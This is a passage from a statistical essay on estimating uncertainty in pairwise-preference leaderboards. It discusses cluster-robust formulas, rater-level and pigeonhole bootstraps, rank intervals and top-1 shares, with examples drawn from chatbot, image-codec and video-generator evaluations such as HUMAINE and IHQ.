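In the five-rater example, each rater's expected count under the model is 12 choices of A out of 20. The first four raters are each 2 below that and the fifth is 8 above, so the squared differences add up to 4 × 4 + 64 = 80. The curvature is 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24. The variance is 5/4 × 80/24², or 0.174, and its square root, converted to rating points, is 72. This is close to the jackknife result, and it doesn't require refitting the model with each rater left out.

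Kovuru and Jannu group votes by judge rather than by task. Each task on CoArena appears only once, so grouping by task would reproduce the ordinary standard errors.

The formula can understate uncertainty. In simulations by MacKinnon and colleagues, tests using the common version found too many false effects, often far too many, and almost always more than tests using the jackknife or wild bootstrap. In one set with 16 clusters and a positive outcome in only 3.4% of cases, the jackknife test had a false positive rate of at most 6.9%, against a target of 5%. With rare outcomes, however, some error rates did not begin to fall until there were perhaps 256 clusters. The same problem could affect items that almost always win or almost always lose. Most of the simulations were harder than a typical leaderboard, because the variable under test had the same value for everyone in a cluster, whereas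 a rater usually sees many different items.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend basing intervals on the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. With five raters, this raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.78, and the interval for A's lead runs from −131 to 271 points. In a later version of their paper, *Cluster-Robust Jackknife and Bootstrap Inference for Logistic Regression Models* (2024), they add the condition that every cluster's influence must become negligible as the data grow. A leaderboard with one very busy rater may not meet that condition.

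### When there are too few judges

Kovuru and Jannu publish a cluster-robust interval only if the judges outnumber the parameters. In their example of five agents and 211 votes, the formula applies if a different person cast each vote. If three people cast all the votes, the leaderboard shows no interval because there are fewer judges than agents.

The judges' sums u_g add up to almost exactly zero at the fitted solution, so three judges provide only two independent directions of variation, while five agents have four independent differences. The formula would therefore assign a variance of about zero to some combinations of ratings, as if the data determined them exactly. Resampling the judges would not help, since three judges allow only ten distinct resamples, all mixtures of the same three records.

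Under this rule, WD would have no intervals, because it has five raters and 30 items. *WorldJen*, with seven annotators and six video generators, would just qualify, although a standard error estimated from seven people has a relative error of nearly 30%. The rule keeps the calculation from breaking down, but it doesn't guarantee a precise interval.

### From standard errors to rank bands

CoArena also shows a range of ranks for each agent. It draws a new rating for every agent from a normal distribution centred on that agent's fitted rating, sorts the agents, and repeats, all without refitting the model. An agent's range covers the middle 95% of its positions, and its top-1 share is the share of draws in which it comes first.

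In the example with 211 votes from different people, agent A is rated 1140 and agent B is rated 1050. With 2,000 draws, A's band is 1 to 2 and its top-1 share is 97.3%. The votes are invented, as are all of the paper's examples, so these figures illustrate the method but don't show how well it works on real data.

The method draws each rating separately and ignores the covariances. Kovuru and Jannu acknowledge this and say that it errs towards wider bands, but for their ratings it errs towards narrower ones on average. They subtract the mean from the scores, so the scores add up to zero, and one can rise only if others fall. This makes the covariances negative on average, and a negative covariance increases the variance of a difference. In the example, separate draws imply a standard error of 46 points for A's lead over B. Including the covariance raises it to 50 and lowers A's top-1 share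 to about 96%.

With m items centred in this way, ignoring the covariances multiplies the variance of a difference by (m − 1)/m on average, which makes it 20% too small for five items but only 4% too small for 27. If the software instead fixes one item's score at zero, as in the image-quality example of Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, the covariances can be positive, and ignoring them then makes the differences look too uncertain. Drawing all the ratings together from their full covariance matrix solves both problems and takes hardly any longer.

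### Choosing between a formula and refits

For a plain Bradley-Terry leaderboard, a cluster-robust formula is enough when many raters have seen each item, no rater dominates, every item has wins and losses from many people, and readers mainly want intervals for scores or leads. The formula is most useful when the leaderboard changes constantly, as in Kovuru and Jannu, who describe a refit every 30 seconds, which leaves no time for thousands of resamples. If the leaderboard changes once a day, there is little reason to avoid refitting, because 10,000 fits take little compute and also show the skewed distributions and unbeaten items that a normal approximation misses.

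The choice is harder for rater-quality models, where avoiding repeated fits would save the most computing time. BBQ and Crowd-BT can produce intervals from a single fit, but they treat a rater's comparisons as independent given the rater's quality. A shared taste for long answers, for example, would not widen the intervals. Aczel and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated coin flips between two equally good items, so the simulated raters had no shared tastes. A cluster-robust version would have to include the estimated rater qualities, because each one depends on the ranking. MacKinnon and colleagues did not test their methods on such models.

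Another option is to switch to a faster model, but the bootstrap should use the same model as the published ranking. If a leaderboard uses Crowd-BT, bootstrapping with plain Bradley-Terry measures the stability of a different leaderboard. Replacing Crowd-BT with BBQ in both the published ranking and the bootstrap avoids this problem, though the ranking may change.

If the analyst has to keep a slow model, they can start with 100 full refits, which would take Crowd-BT 25 hours on HUMAINE. These give standard errors to within about 7% and can be used to check a shortcut, such as a Newton step or a formula. If the shortcut reproduces both the spread of the scores and the order of the leading items in those resamples, it can replace the remaining refits. If it doesn't, or if the conclusion depends on a close top-1 share, the remaining refits are worth running in full.

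## What redrawing raters shows about ranking stability

The refits produce thousands of rankings of the same items, and the usual ways of summarizing them can give different impressions of one leaderboard. On one image dataset, Aczel and colleagues found that Bayes-BT put the expected winner first in about 75% of resamples and BBQ did so in 99%, but the two methods' rankings matched the full reference ranking about equally well.

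### Summarizing the resamples

The top-1 share covers only first place, but a rank interval can describe any item. Its endpoints are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the item's ranks across the resamples. If a chatbot comes first in 60% of resamples, second in 25%, third in 12% and fourth in 3%, its 95% rank interval runs from 1 to 4 and its average rank is 1.58. The 95% level applies to each item separately, so with 28 items, one or two intervals would miss the true rank on average, even if each had exactly 95% coverage.

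Kendall's tau compares two complete rankings by counting the pairs of items that they put in opposite orders. If D pairs are reversed among n items, then

τ = 1 − 4D / (n(n − 1)).

Twenty-eight items form 378 pairs, so a tau of 0.837 means about 31 pairs are reversed. Among six items, which form only 15 pairs, the same tau would mean about one reversed pair. The average tau over the resamples converts to an average number of reversed pairs in the same way.

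Aczel and colleagues compute tau against a reference ranking and use the same ranking to define the expected winner, so both of their measures depend on which ranking they chose.

### Results on eight datasets

The table shows how often each method put the expected winner first. Two of the eight datasets, IHQ-screened and IHQ-unscreened, together make up a third, IHQ-all.

| Dataset | Raters | Items | Comparisons | Crowd-BT | Bayes-BT | BBQ |
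|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 1,977 | 27 | 105,220 | 85.6% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| MT-Bench | 65 | 6 | 3,355 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| WD | 5 | 30 | 16,659 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| HiFiC | 20 | 9 | 5,220 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| ConHa | 40 | 8 | 1,531 | 66.6% | 57.3% | 77.1% |
| IHQ-all | 112 | 28 | 4,074 | 85.3% | 75.1% | 99.3% |
| IHQ-screened | 50 | 28 | 2,012 | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
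| IHQ-unscreened | 62 | 28 | 2,062 | 33.2% | 24.3% | 61.9% |

The next table gives the average tau, with the equivalent number of reversed pairs in brackets.

| Dataset | Pairs of items | Crowd-BT | Bayes-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE | 351 | 0.939 (10.8) | 0.944 (9.8) | 0.946 (9.4) |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 0.974 (0.2) | 0.957 (0.3) | 0.968 (0.2) |
| WD | 435 | 0.928 (15.7) | 0.946 (11.8) | 0.936 (13.9) |
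| HiFiC | 36 | 0.937 (1.1) | 0.929 (1.3) | 0.953 (0.9) |
| ConHa | 28 | 0.918 (1.1) | 0.911 (1.2) | 0.927 (1.0) |
| IHQ-all | 378 | 0.925 (14.3) | 0.924 (14.4) | 0.927 (13.8) |
| IHQ-screened | 378 | 0.917 (15.7) | 0.912 (16.7) | 0.913 (16.4) |
| IHQ-unscreened | 378 | 0.848 (28.7) | 0.851 (28.2) | 0.856 (27.2) |

Both tables use figures from an earlier version of the paper. The published version gives slightly different figures for HUMAINE and IHQ, including the HUMAINE shares discussed earlier. The top-1 shares differ between versions by about as much as Monte Carlo error would produce. BBQ's lead over Bayes-BT on HUMAINE is 0.2 points in one version and 1.1 in the other, which supports the earlier conclusion that 1,000 resamples are too few to separate the two.

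The two versions also help explain the discrepancy in tau noted earlier. BBQ's average tau on IHQ-all is 0.9270 in the earlier version and 0.9211 in the published one, while the tests of different priors give 0.9275 at the same settings. Aczel and colleagues probably changed the reference ranking for the main experiment but kept the older one for the tests of priors.

BBQ has the highest or joint highest top-1 share on every dataset, and the highest tau on five of the eight. Aczel and colleagues attribute the results on the other three to uniformly good raters, because a model of rater quality then has little to correct. WD's five raters, for example, were probably researchers who had worked on one of the codecs. This explanation is plausible, but the paper has no separate measure of rater quality for WD or MT-Bench.

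### Why first place can move while the order holds

The three methods hardly differ in tau. Except on WD, the best and worst are at most about 1.5 reversed pairs apart. But their top-1 shares on IHQ-unscreened range from 24% to 62%.

First place often depends on the gap between two items, whereas tau averages over all pairs. In a list of 28, most pairs are far enough apart that no plausible change of raters would reverse them. Swapping the top two codecs lowers tau no more than swapping the 17th and 18th, a change few readers would care about.

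On IHQ-all, BBQ ranks the expected winner first in 24 more of every 100 resamples than Bayes-BT does. If each of those resamples differed by only one swap at the top, the methods would differ by an average of 0.24 reversed pairs per resample. They actually differ by about 0.6 pairs, which is still a tiny fraction of the 378 pairs.

A high tau doesn't show that first place is secure. Tau can also be low when first place is secure, because one item may lead by a wide margin while the rest of the list is in almost random order. A leaderboard needs to report the top-1 share if people use it to pick a single chatbot, and rank intervals for the chatbots in the middle if people use it to compare those.

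### Screened and unscreened raters

IHQ ("inhomogeneous rater quality") comes closest to an experiment on who the raters are. Each rater saw an original image and two compressed versions, and chose the version that looked more like the original. The software picked pairs uniformly at random and didn't allow ties.

The 50 screened raters had passed tests of colour vision, display quality and sensitivity to low contrast. Some tests asked them to find a light grey shape on white or a dark grey shape on black. They had also completed training comparisons in which they had to choose the better image. The other 62 raters had not gone through this process. In the published version, the top-1 shares are:

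| Raters | Comparisons | Bayes-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 screened | 2,012 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| All 112 | 4,074 | 75.3% | 99.3% |
| 62 unscreened | 2,062 | 23.6% | 61.4% |

With Bayes-BT, first place was more stable using only the screened raters' half of the data than using all of it. Adding 62 people and doubling the number of comparisons lowered the winner's share by almost 24 points. With BBQ, the share fell by less than a point. A team could therefore have had at least as secure a winner without paying for the other half.

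Random guessing doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. If only two codecs are competing for first place and the winner's lead is roughly normally distributed, a top-1 share of 98.9% corresponds to a lead of 2.3 standard errors. If the unscreened raters had guessed at random on every pair, adding them would have halved the lead and reduced the standard error by a factor of √2. The lead would still have been 1.6 standard errors, giving a share of about 95% instead of 75%.

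The unscreened raters' votes reproduced most of the reference order, so they were not choosing at random. About 28 of 378 pairs were reversed, whereas random rankings would reverse 189 on average. These raters seem to have seen the large differences between codecs but favoured a different codec at the top. Some may have missed fine detail because of their screens or eyesight, but these data can't establish the cause, because the screened group also differed in training and the study did not assign people to the groups at random.

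Aczel and colleagues also compare each rater's estimated quality with how often that rater agrees with the final ranking. The correlation is 0.55 among screened raters and 0.72 among unscreened ones, and they conclude that BBQ can identify reliable raters. The correlations are weak support for this, because BBQ estimates quality from a rater's agreement with the ranking. The screening tests provide better evidence, since BBQ doesn't use their results. Several unscreened raters had both low agreement and low estimated quality, and some of them agreed with the ranking less than half the time.

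BBQ makes the winner more stable partly by giving less weight to raters who disagree with the majority. That is reasonable when raters judge which image looks more like the original, because a rater can fail to see a difference. It is harder to justify for chatbot answers, where a careful rater may disagree because they have different tastes.

BBQ's largest advantage is also on IHQ. The paper discloses that Mabyduck, which employed Aczel and Theis, paid for the IHQ study and ran it on its own platform. The results would be more convincing if a group with no stake in rater-quality models reproduced them, though the conflict of interest doesn't make them wrong.

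### Stability and agreement with an outside ranking

The published version uses the public HUMAINE leaderboard as the reference for HUMAINE, and the leaderboard of CLIC 2024, an image-compression challenge that supplied the codecs, as the reference for IHQ. The top-1 shares for these datasets therefore reflect both how stable first place is and whether the leading item also ranks first on the outside leaderboard.

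Bayes-BT's 23.6% on IHQ-unscreened could mean that first place moves among several codecs across resamples. It could also mean that one rival comes first in the other 76.4%, which would make the winner fairly stable but different from CLIC's. More raters of the same kind would help with the first problem, but in the second case they would only make the rival win more consistently.

Tau has the same problem when each resample is compared with the outside leaderboard. Suppose the full-data ranking differs from that leaderboard in 20 pairs. Even if every resample reproduced the full-data ranking exactly, tau would reflect 20 reversed pairs each time. An analyst can instead measure stability by comparing each resample with the full-data ranking, and measure agreement by comparing the full-data ranking once with the outside leaderboard. It also helps to publish the top-1 share of every item that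 comes first in any resample, not only the expected winner's.

An outside reference is still useful when it comes from other people's judgments. The IHQ raters judged the CLIC codecs in a new study, so agreement with CLIC is some evidence that the winner would stay the same with different raters and a different platform. CLIC calculated its ranking with the same Google Research program that Aczel and colleagues use for Crowd-BT, so the choice of reference should favour Crowd-BT if it favours any method. This makes BBQ's higher share more impressive.

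Agreement with the HUMAINE leaderboard is much weaker evidence of a method's accuracy, because the leaderboard is based largely on the same votes as the public dataset. Such agreement mostly shows that a different statistical model produces the same winner from the same data.

### How the prior can make a winner look stable

Aczel and colleagues tested whether their results depend on the priors and concluded that the main findings hold over a broad range of them. That conclusion is too strong for the top-1 shares. The next table shows the results on IHQ-all when they changed the shape of the Gamma prior on the item strengths and kept its rate at 0.1.

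| Shape of the prior | Bayes-BT: top-1 share | Bayes-BT: reversed pairs | BBQ: top-1 share | BBQ: reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (main experiment) | 76.9% | 14.4 | 99.1% | 13.7 |
| 20 | 92.6% | 14.7 | 99.8% | 14.6 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 18.1 | 100% | 17.6 |

Strengthening the prior by raising its shape from 5 to 100 cuts BBQ's lead over Bayes-BT from 22 points to half a point. It also moves the full order further from the reference, by nearly four pairs for both methods. On ConHa, the same change raises Bayes-BT from 56.5% to 72.0% and leaves BBQ almost unchanged at about 77%, so BBQ keeps a smaller lead.

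A prior with shape a has a curvature of about a − 1 for each item's log-strength, which measures how firmly the prior holds the score near the average. Each comparison adds at most 0.25 to the curvature, so the 291 comparisons for a typical codec in IHQ-all add at most 73. The votes therefore outweigh a prior with shape 5, whose curvature is 4, but not one with shape 100, whose curvature is 99.

A prior that strong pulls the strengths close together, so an item's position depends mainly on its wins minus its losses, which favors items with more comparisons. A codec that won 70% of 320 comparisons has 128 more wins than losses, while one that won 72% of 280 has only 123 more. If they faced equally strong opponents, the second codec has the better record, but it ranks lower under the strong prior. Something like this may explain the rise in Bayes-BT's share, but the published results do not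 include the win counts needed to confirm it.

Aczel and colleagues also varied the rate of the Gamma prior from 0.02 to 2, but this cannot affect the ranking because it multiplies every strength by the same number. Apart from small effects of the stopping rule, the four rates are four repeats of the same experiment. With a shape of 5, Bayes-BT's shares were 76.3%, 76.9%, 73.5% and 77.2%, which differ about as much as one would expect from 1,000 resamples each.

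Varying the prior on rater quality gives good evidence that BBQ's advantage in the main experiment comes from weighting the raters. A Beta(10, 2) prior has a mean quality of 0.83 and carries as much weight as 10 comparisons. A Beta(200, 2) prior has a mean of 0.99 and carries as much weight as 200, far more than the 36 comparisons of a typical IHQ rater, so BBQ treats nearly everyone as reliable. As the first parameter rose from 10 to 50 to 200, BBQ's top-1 share on IHQ-all fell from 99.0% to 90.0% to 80.1%, close to Bayes-BT's 77%. On ConHa it fell from 78.8% to 58.6%, against 56.5% for Bayes-BT.

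The opposite extreme shows why a high top-1 share is not enough. A Beta(2, 50) prior sets BBQ's expected rate of guessing by raters at about 96%. With this prior, the expected winner came first in every resample of IHQ-all, but about 20 pairs reversed, compared with 14 under the usual prior. A leaderboard that listed its chatbots alphabetically would also have the same winner in every resample, whoever voted, so stability is worth measuring only for a method that one already has reason to trust.

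### More raters or more comparisons

A team with money for more votes can recruit new raters or ask current raters for more. Aczel and colleagues tested both options on IHQ-all. They first varied the number of raters, keeping all of each rater's comparisons, and then varied the number of comparisons per rater, keeping all the raters.

Adding raters and adding comparisons per rater both clearly raised the top-1 share and tau. The methods again had similar taus and differed only in top-1 share. BBQ's advantage over Bayes-BT grew with the amount of data in both tests. With few raters or few comparisons per rater, BBQ did about as well as Crowd-BT, and Bayes-BT could do better than Crowd-BT.

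BBQ needs several comparisons from each rater to estimate how reliable that rater is. The standard prior contributes two-thirds of the weight in the quality estimate for a rater with only five comparisons, and 22% for a rater with 36. BBQ also needs several raters, because it can estimate a rater's reliability only by comparing their choices with those of others.

Crowd-BT failed to converge with one or two raters. Aczel and colleagues present this as an advantage of BBQ's fitting algorithm, but the priors may matter at least as much. One rater's 36 comparisons can barely connect 28 codecs, let alone give each one both wins and losses, so a fit without a prior or penalty would usually have no finite solution.

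The test doesn't show which way of spending the money is better, because the total number of comparisons grew in both cases. A fair test would hold the total fixed, for example by comparing 100 raters who make 20 comparisons each with 50 who make 40. For a plain Bradley-Terry fit, the earlier variance formula gives a lower variance with the 100 raters. A rater-quality model might do better with the 50, since it would have more data on each rater.

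### Who are the 1,977 raters in HUMAINE?

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. Each participant chooses a topic and talks to two unnamed chatbots for at least three turns, sending every message to both at once. The participant then compares the chatbots on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust and safety, and picks an overall winner. Participants can choose a tie on any of the four criteria or on the overall result.

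Petrova and colleagues report 119,890 judgments on 28 chatbots from 23,404 participants. Aczel and colleagues report 105,220 comparisons of 27 chatbots, but from only 1,977 raters. This large difference in the number of raters matters because the bootstrap redraws raters.

Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), which announced the first release, describes 27 chatbots and 21,352 sets of feedback. Each set contains five judgments, for a total of 106,760. The public dataset lists each judgment in a separate row and is slightly smaller than the one behind the leaderboard, partly because of changes in consent. Aczel and colleagues almost certainly pooled the five judgments as if they were separate comparisons, since their total of 105,220 comparisons is exactly five times 21,044.

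The total is also too high for ties to have been removed. Petrova and colleagues report that participants called a tie 10% of the time for the overall winner and 65% of the time for trust and safety. Dropping ties would have removed roughly 30% of all judgments. Since neither Bayes-BT nor BBQ has a tie outcome, the ties must have entered the fit in some other form, such as half a win for each chatbot.

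The raters counted in HUMAINE are probably demographic profiles, such as white Labour voters in the UK aged 45, rather than individual people. The public dataset gives each participant's age, ethnic group, political affiliation and country, but no ID, so its users cannot tell which judgments came from the same person. The natural substitute is to treat everyone with the same four characteristics as one rater. The four fields allow a few thousand combinations, and 21,044 sets of feedback could plausibly fill about 2,000 of them, with an average of 10.6 sets each.

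Prolific's own figures may not count distinct people either. An earlier abstract of *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* reports 21,352 participants, the same as the number of sets of feedback in the first release. People could take part more than once, so this looks like a count of participations. Prolific's *Product Updates* later mentions nearly 27,000 evaluators and 29 chatbots. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 chatbots and runs through June 2026, but it gives only 23,707 people, 9,681 of whom had made two or more comparisons. A count of distinct people should not fall as a study grows. The number of people behind the 27-chatbot dataset is therefore uncertain but probably far above 1,977.

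If the raters are profiles, the bootstrap is still usable. A person's judgments nearly always fall under the same profile, so redrawing profiles keeps those judgments together, along with those of similar people. With almost 2,000 profiles, the standard errors should also be fairly precise. But the estimates of rater quality lose most of their meaning, because each averages over careful and careless people who share an age and a party. Those averages should vary less than individual quality does, which may be why BBQ hardly improves on Bayes-BT here.

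The pooling makes it more important not to redraw single comparisons. Prolific finds that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five judgments, so people mostly record one general impression five times. If all five are equally correlated, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 and a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.56, or 3.25. This correlation alone would make the standard errors from a comparison-level bootstrap too small by a factor of about 1.8. The earlier estimate for HUMAINE, a factor of 1.09, was based on a correlation of only 0.05 and is too low for the pooled data.

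### HUMAINE's own probability for its leader

Petrova and colleagues give Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a 95.6% probability of being the best of their 28 chatbots. In the first release, which covered 27 chatbots, the probability was about 97%. These probabilities are calculated differently from the top-1 shares of 97.4% and 98.5% from Bayes-BT and BBQ in the published version, though the values are similar.

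HUMAINE uses a Bayesian model, so a single fit produces a probability distribution over the chatbots' strengths, called the posterior. The model gives ties their own probability, adjusts each chatbot's strength for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics, and then weights the groups to match the census. Petrova and colleagues draw many sets of strengths from the posterior, rank the chatbots in each, and count how often each one comes first, but they never redraw the participants.

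The model has no term for the individual participant, so under it, two judgments by one person are no more alike than judgments by two people with the same demographics. This probably matters little for the 95.6% figure. That figure uses only the overall-winner question, and most people judged few pairs, so they would rarely have seen Gemini 2.5 Pro more than once or twice. A rater-level bootstrap would capture the similarity between one person's judgments, but it requires participant IDs.

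The remaining difference is small: with a single close rival, 95.6% corresponds to a lead of 1.7 standard errors and 97.4% to 1.9. Pooling could account for a gap of that size, because the average of five related judgments is somewhat less noisy than one. But the pooled ranking also measures something different, since it counts trust and fluidity as much as the overall verdict. In the first release, xAI's Grok 3 had a small edge over Gemini 2.5 Pro on trust and safety.

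Neither calculation predicts how long a leader will last. By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fifth of 51 chatbots in Prolific's preference ranking, behind three newer Google models and one from Anthropic. Its high probability in 2025 applied only to the chatbots in that comparison.

### Why near-ties make rank statements unreliable

These percentages are least trustworthy when the leading items are almost equal. Suppose A and B are equally good in the whole population. In any one study, A will still lead or trail by some number of standard errors, z, purely because of who took part. The bootstrap centres its resamples on the observed lead, so the share in which A finishes ahead is about Φ(z), where Φ is the normal distribution function.

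If the two items are exactly tied, z has a standard normal distribution, so A's share, Φ(z), is equally likely to take any value between 0% and 100%. In one study out of ten, one of the items will have a share of at least 95% even though neither is better. The leading item's share will average 75%, when the correct figure would be 50%.

Recruiting more raters doesn't solve this. The standard error and the typical accidental lead shrink at the same rate, so their ratio keeps the same distribution. Taking more resamples only estimates the misleading share more precisely. Posterior probabilities such as HUMAINE's behave much the same way when two items are tied.

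The bootstrap works well for scores because a small change in the data changes a score only slightly. But a rank can jump when two scores cross, however small the change, which also makes rank intervals less reliable. If ten codecs in the middle of a list are equally good, chance will still put them in some order. The resamples will vary around that order, so the interval for the highest-ranked of the ten may leave out the lower places, even though that codec is no better than the other nine.

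One remedy is to draw fewer raters in each resample than the data contain, a method called the m-out-of-n bootstrap. With m raters drawn from R, the scores vary more, and A's share becomes approximately

Φ(z√(m/R)).

If an analyst draws 28 of 112 raters, the square root of the fraction drawn is one half. An item with a chance lead of 1.96 standard errors then stays ahead in 84% of redraws, instead of 97.5% when all 112 are redrawn. If two items were tied, one would lead in at least 95% of redraws in about one study in 1,000, instead of one in ten.

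The drawback is that real leads look weaker too. The 98.9% share that Bayes-BT gave the winner among the 50 screened raters would fall to about 87% if each resample drew a quarter of them. In larger studies the method distinguishes real leads from ties better, provided that m grows but becomes a smaller fraction of R. A lead of 2 standard errors with 112 raters would be about 19 standard errors with 10,000. Drawing 1,000 of those 10,000 would reduce it to an effective 6 standard errors, which would still put A first in practically every resample, while a tied pair would usually have shares much closer to 50%.

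No formula gives the right m for every leaderboard, so an analyst should try several values and report them with the results. Very small resamples also leave out more items and leave more of the remaining items unbeaten, so the method can't be used on datasets with few raters, such as WD. The reduced share guards against false confidence in a winner, but it no longer estimates how often a repeat of the full study would produce the same winner.

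The simpler option for most leaderboards is to avoid exact ranks that the data can't support. The ordinary bootstrap gives a sound interval for the difference between two scores even when the true difference is zero, as long as there are enough raters and the scores stay finite. Prolific now groups the chatbots on its leaderboard into statistical tiers so that readers don't treat ranks as more precise than the data allow.

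## What redrawing raters alone leaves out

A rater-level bootstrap resamples only the raters a study recruited. Every resample keeps the same prompts, the same way of choosing pairs and the same kinds of people. A ranking can therefore be almost identical across 10,000 resamples and still change when the study is repeated with new prompts or with raters recruited elsewhere.

### Prompts that many raters share

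On Arena, visitors write their own prompts, so a new set of raters also means new prompts. Many other studies give all raters the same material. Suppose 20 raters each compare chatbots A and B on the same 50 prompts, and several of the prompts happen to suit A. A gains votes from all 20 raters, and resampling the raters can't remove that advantage because they all judged the same prompts.

Owen accounts for this by giving each prompt a deviation of its own, next to the rater's deviation and the error. The true variance of A's share of the votes is then

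(νᵣₐₜₑᵣ σ²ᵣₐₜₑᵣ + νₚᵣₒₘₚₜ σ²ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ + σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ) / N,

where νₚᵣₒₘₚₜ is the duplication coefficient calculated for prompts instead of raters. In the example, νᵣₐₜₑᵣ is 50 and νₚᵣₒₘₚₜ is 20. Sometimes the shared material matters far more than the people: in the Netflix data, the coefficient is about 646 for customers and 56,200 for movies.

The pigeonhole bootstrap varies both. Owen named it after a 1956 sampling model by Cornfield and Tukey. For each resample, the analyst:

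1. draws raters with replacement;
2. separately draws prompts with replacement;
3. keeps the comparisons whose rater and prompt both came up, and fits the ranking to them.

A comparison's weight is the number of times its rater was drawn multiplied by the number of times its prompt was drawn. If the rater was drawn twice and the prompt three times, the comparison counts six times.

The next table compares the methods in the example with 20 raters and 50 prompts, assuming that A and B are closely matched and that raters account for 5% of the variance in single outcomes, prompts for 10% and error for 85%. It omits small corrections for the limited numbers of raters and prompts.

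| What the analyst redraws | Standard error of A's share |
|---|---|
| Single comparisons | 1.6 points |
| Prompts only | 2.7 points |
| Raters only | 2.9 points |
| Raters, then prompts separately for each rater | 3.3 points |
| Raters and prompts (pigeonhole) | 4.3 points |
| Correct value | 3.7 points |

If A wins 57% of the votes, redrawing only the raters gives a 95% interval from 51.3% to 62.7%, and A looks like the clear winner. The correct standard error gives 49.8% to 64.2%, which includes a tie.

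The pigeonhole interval is too wide, from 48.6% to 65.4%, because it multiplies two random weights. The weights for raters and prompts each have a mean of 1 and a variance of about 1, so the average of each squared weight is 2. The average squared product is 4, and the variance of the product is 4 − 1 = 3. The error in a single comparison therefore counts three times instead of once. Owen shows that the estimated variance comes to about

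((νᵣₐₜₑᵣ + 2) σ²ᵣₐₜₑᵣ + (νₚᵣₒₘₚₜ + 2) σ²ₚᵣₒₘₚₜ + 3σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ) / N.

The excess is small when both coefficients are large and error doesn't dominate. Owen and Eckles estimate that with two factors, the bootstrap variance is at worst about three times the true variance, which makes the standard error about 1.7 times its true value. Their version, which multiplies independent random weights, works for any number of factors, but a third factor raises the worst case to about seven times the true variance.

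No resampling method can remove this flaw completely. Owen cites a 2000 proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance, even for a simple average in a complete table where every rater judges every prompt. Owen mentions a correction that subtracts twice the comparison-level variance from the pigeonhole variance. In the example this gives the correct 3.7 points. But the result can be negative in other datasets, and it is only a variance, so it can't provide top-1 shares.

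The pigeonhole bootstrap is a poor choice when each prompt appears only once, as is probably true of most prompts on Arena. Drawing raters already varies the prompts, and drawing prompts as well can nearly triple the variance for no benefit. Drawing both also leaves only about 40% of the original comparisons in a typical resample, instead of 63%, so more items go unbeaten. Models of rater quality need care too, because if a prompt is drawn three times, a rater's one answer to it looks like three separate pieces of evidence about that rater.

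### Drawing tasks within raters

The fourth row of the table is a nested bootstrap. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a study in which 51 lawyers judged AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. The researchers varied the AI model's instructions to produce answers at three levels of quality. Each resample draws lawyers, then draws from the tasks each of those lawyers completed, keeping the three judgments on a task together.

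Because the second draw is separate for each lawyer, a resample may drop a task from one lawyer's record and repeat it in another's. The task rarely disappears for everyone, so any effect it has on all the lawyers mostly averages out. In the example with 20 raters, the nested bootstrap counts the prompt variance once instead of 20 times and the error twice instead of once. The extra error offsets less than half of the missing prompt variance, so the standard error is about a tenth too small. It would be a third too small if prompts accounted for 30% of the variance and error for 65%.

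The main result of Yang and colleagues does not depend on this. The lawyers preferred the better answer in 66.9% of direct comparisons, while scoring answers against a checklist identified it only 54.2% of the time. The difference is 12.7 points, with an interval from 6.7 to 18.6 that would stay above zero even if the standard error doubled. In a smaller experiment on answer length, they redrew only the 12 participating lawyers and state that the resulting interval ignores dependence within tasks.

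### What published intervals cover

Other studies from 2026 redraw different things. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes on 116 chatbots from compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and redrew single battles. *WorldJen* redraws single votes for its human ranking of video generators, but prompts for a second ranking judged by an AI model. The Video2World study, from *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), redraws source videos. *AmbiHTMLBench* redraws document pages.

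| Ranking or result | What the analysts redraw | What the interval covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zilinskas and colleagues | Battles | New votes, as if each came from a different person | Repeated votes by one user |
| *WorldJen*, human judges | Votes | New votes, as if each came from a different person | The choice of seven annotators and 50 prompts |
| *WorldJen*, AI judge | Prompts | New prompts for the same AI judge | The choice of judge |
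| Tang and colleagues | Source videos | New videos for the same 12 raters | The choice of raters |
| *AmbiHTMLBench* | Pages | New pages, scored by the same formula | The people whose votes set the formula |
| Yang and colleagues | Lawyers, then each lawyer's tasks | New lawyers | Most of a task's shared effect on all lawyers |

How much this omission matters depends partly on how often each rater sees the same system. Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that redrawing battles cannot account for repeated users. With 116 chatbots, however, someone who voted 50 times would see a given chatbot less than once on average, so the intervals are probably only slightly too narrow. In the study by Tang and colleagues, each of the 12 raters saw a given system about four times. At the correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, leaving out the raters makes the standard errors about 10% too small.

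The problem is much worse in *WorldJen*. Three of its seven annotators cast 750 votes each, or 83% of the total, so the panel gives about as much information on differences between people as four annotators with equal numbers of votes would. Most of the disagreement between annotators also reflects persistent differences rather than momentary carelessness. One annotator judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time, whereas different annotators agreed only 66.9% of the time.

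*WorldJen* also shows why readers shouldn't compare the widths of intervals that cover different sources of uncertainty. The interval for the leading model, Google's Veo 3.1 Fast, spans 40 points in the human ranking and 138 in the AI judge's ranking. The AI ranking uses 750 outcomes instead of 2,696, but that would make its interval only 1.9 times as wide. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from redrawing prompts. Each model made one video per prompt, so a lucky video can win several comparisons at once. The human ranking has the same weakness, with about 18 votes on each video, but its interval leaves out this uncertainty, so the difference in width exaggerates how much more certain the human ranking is.

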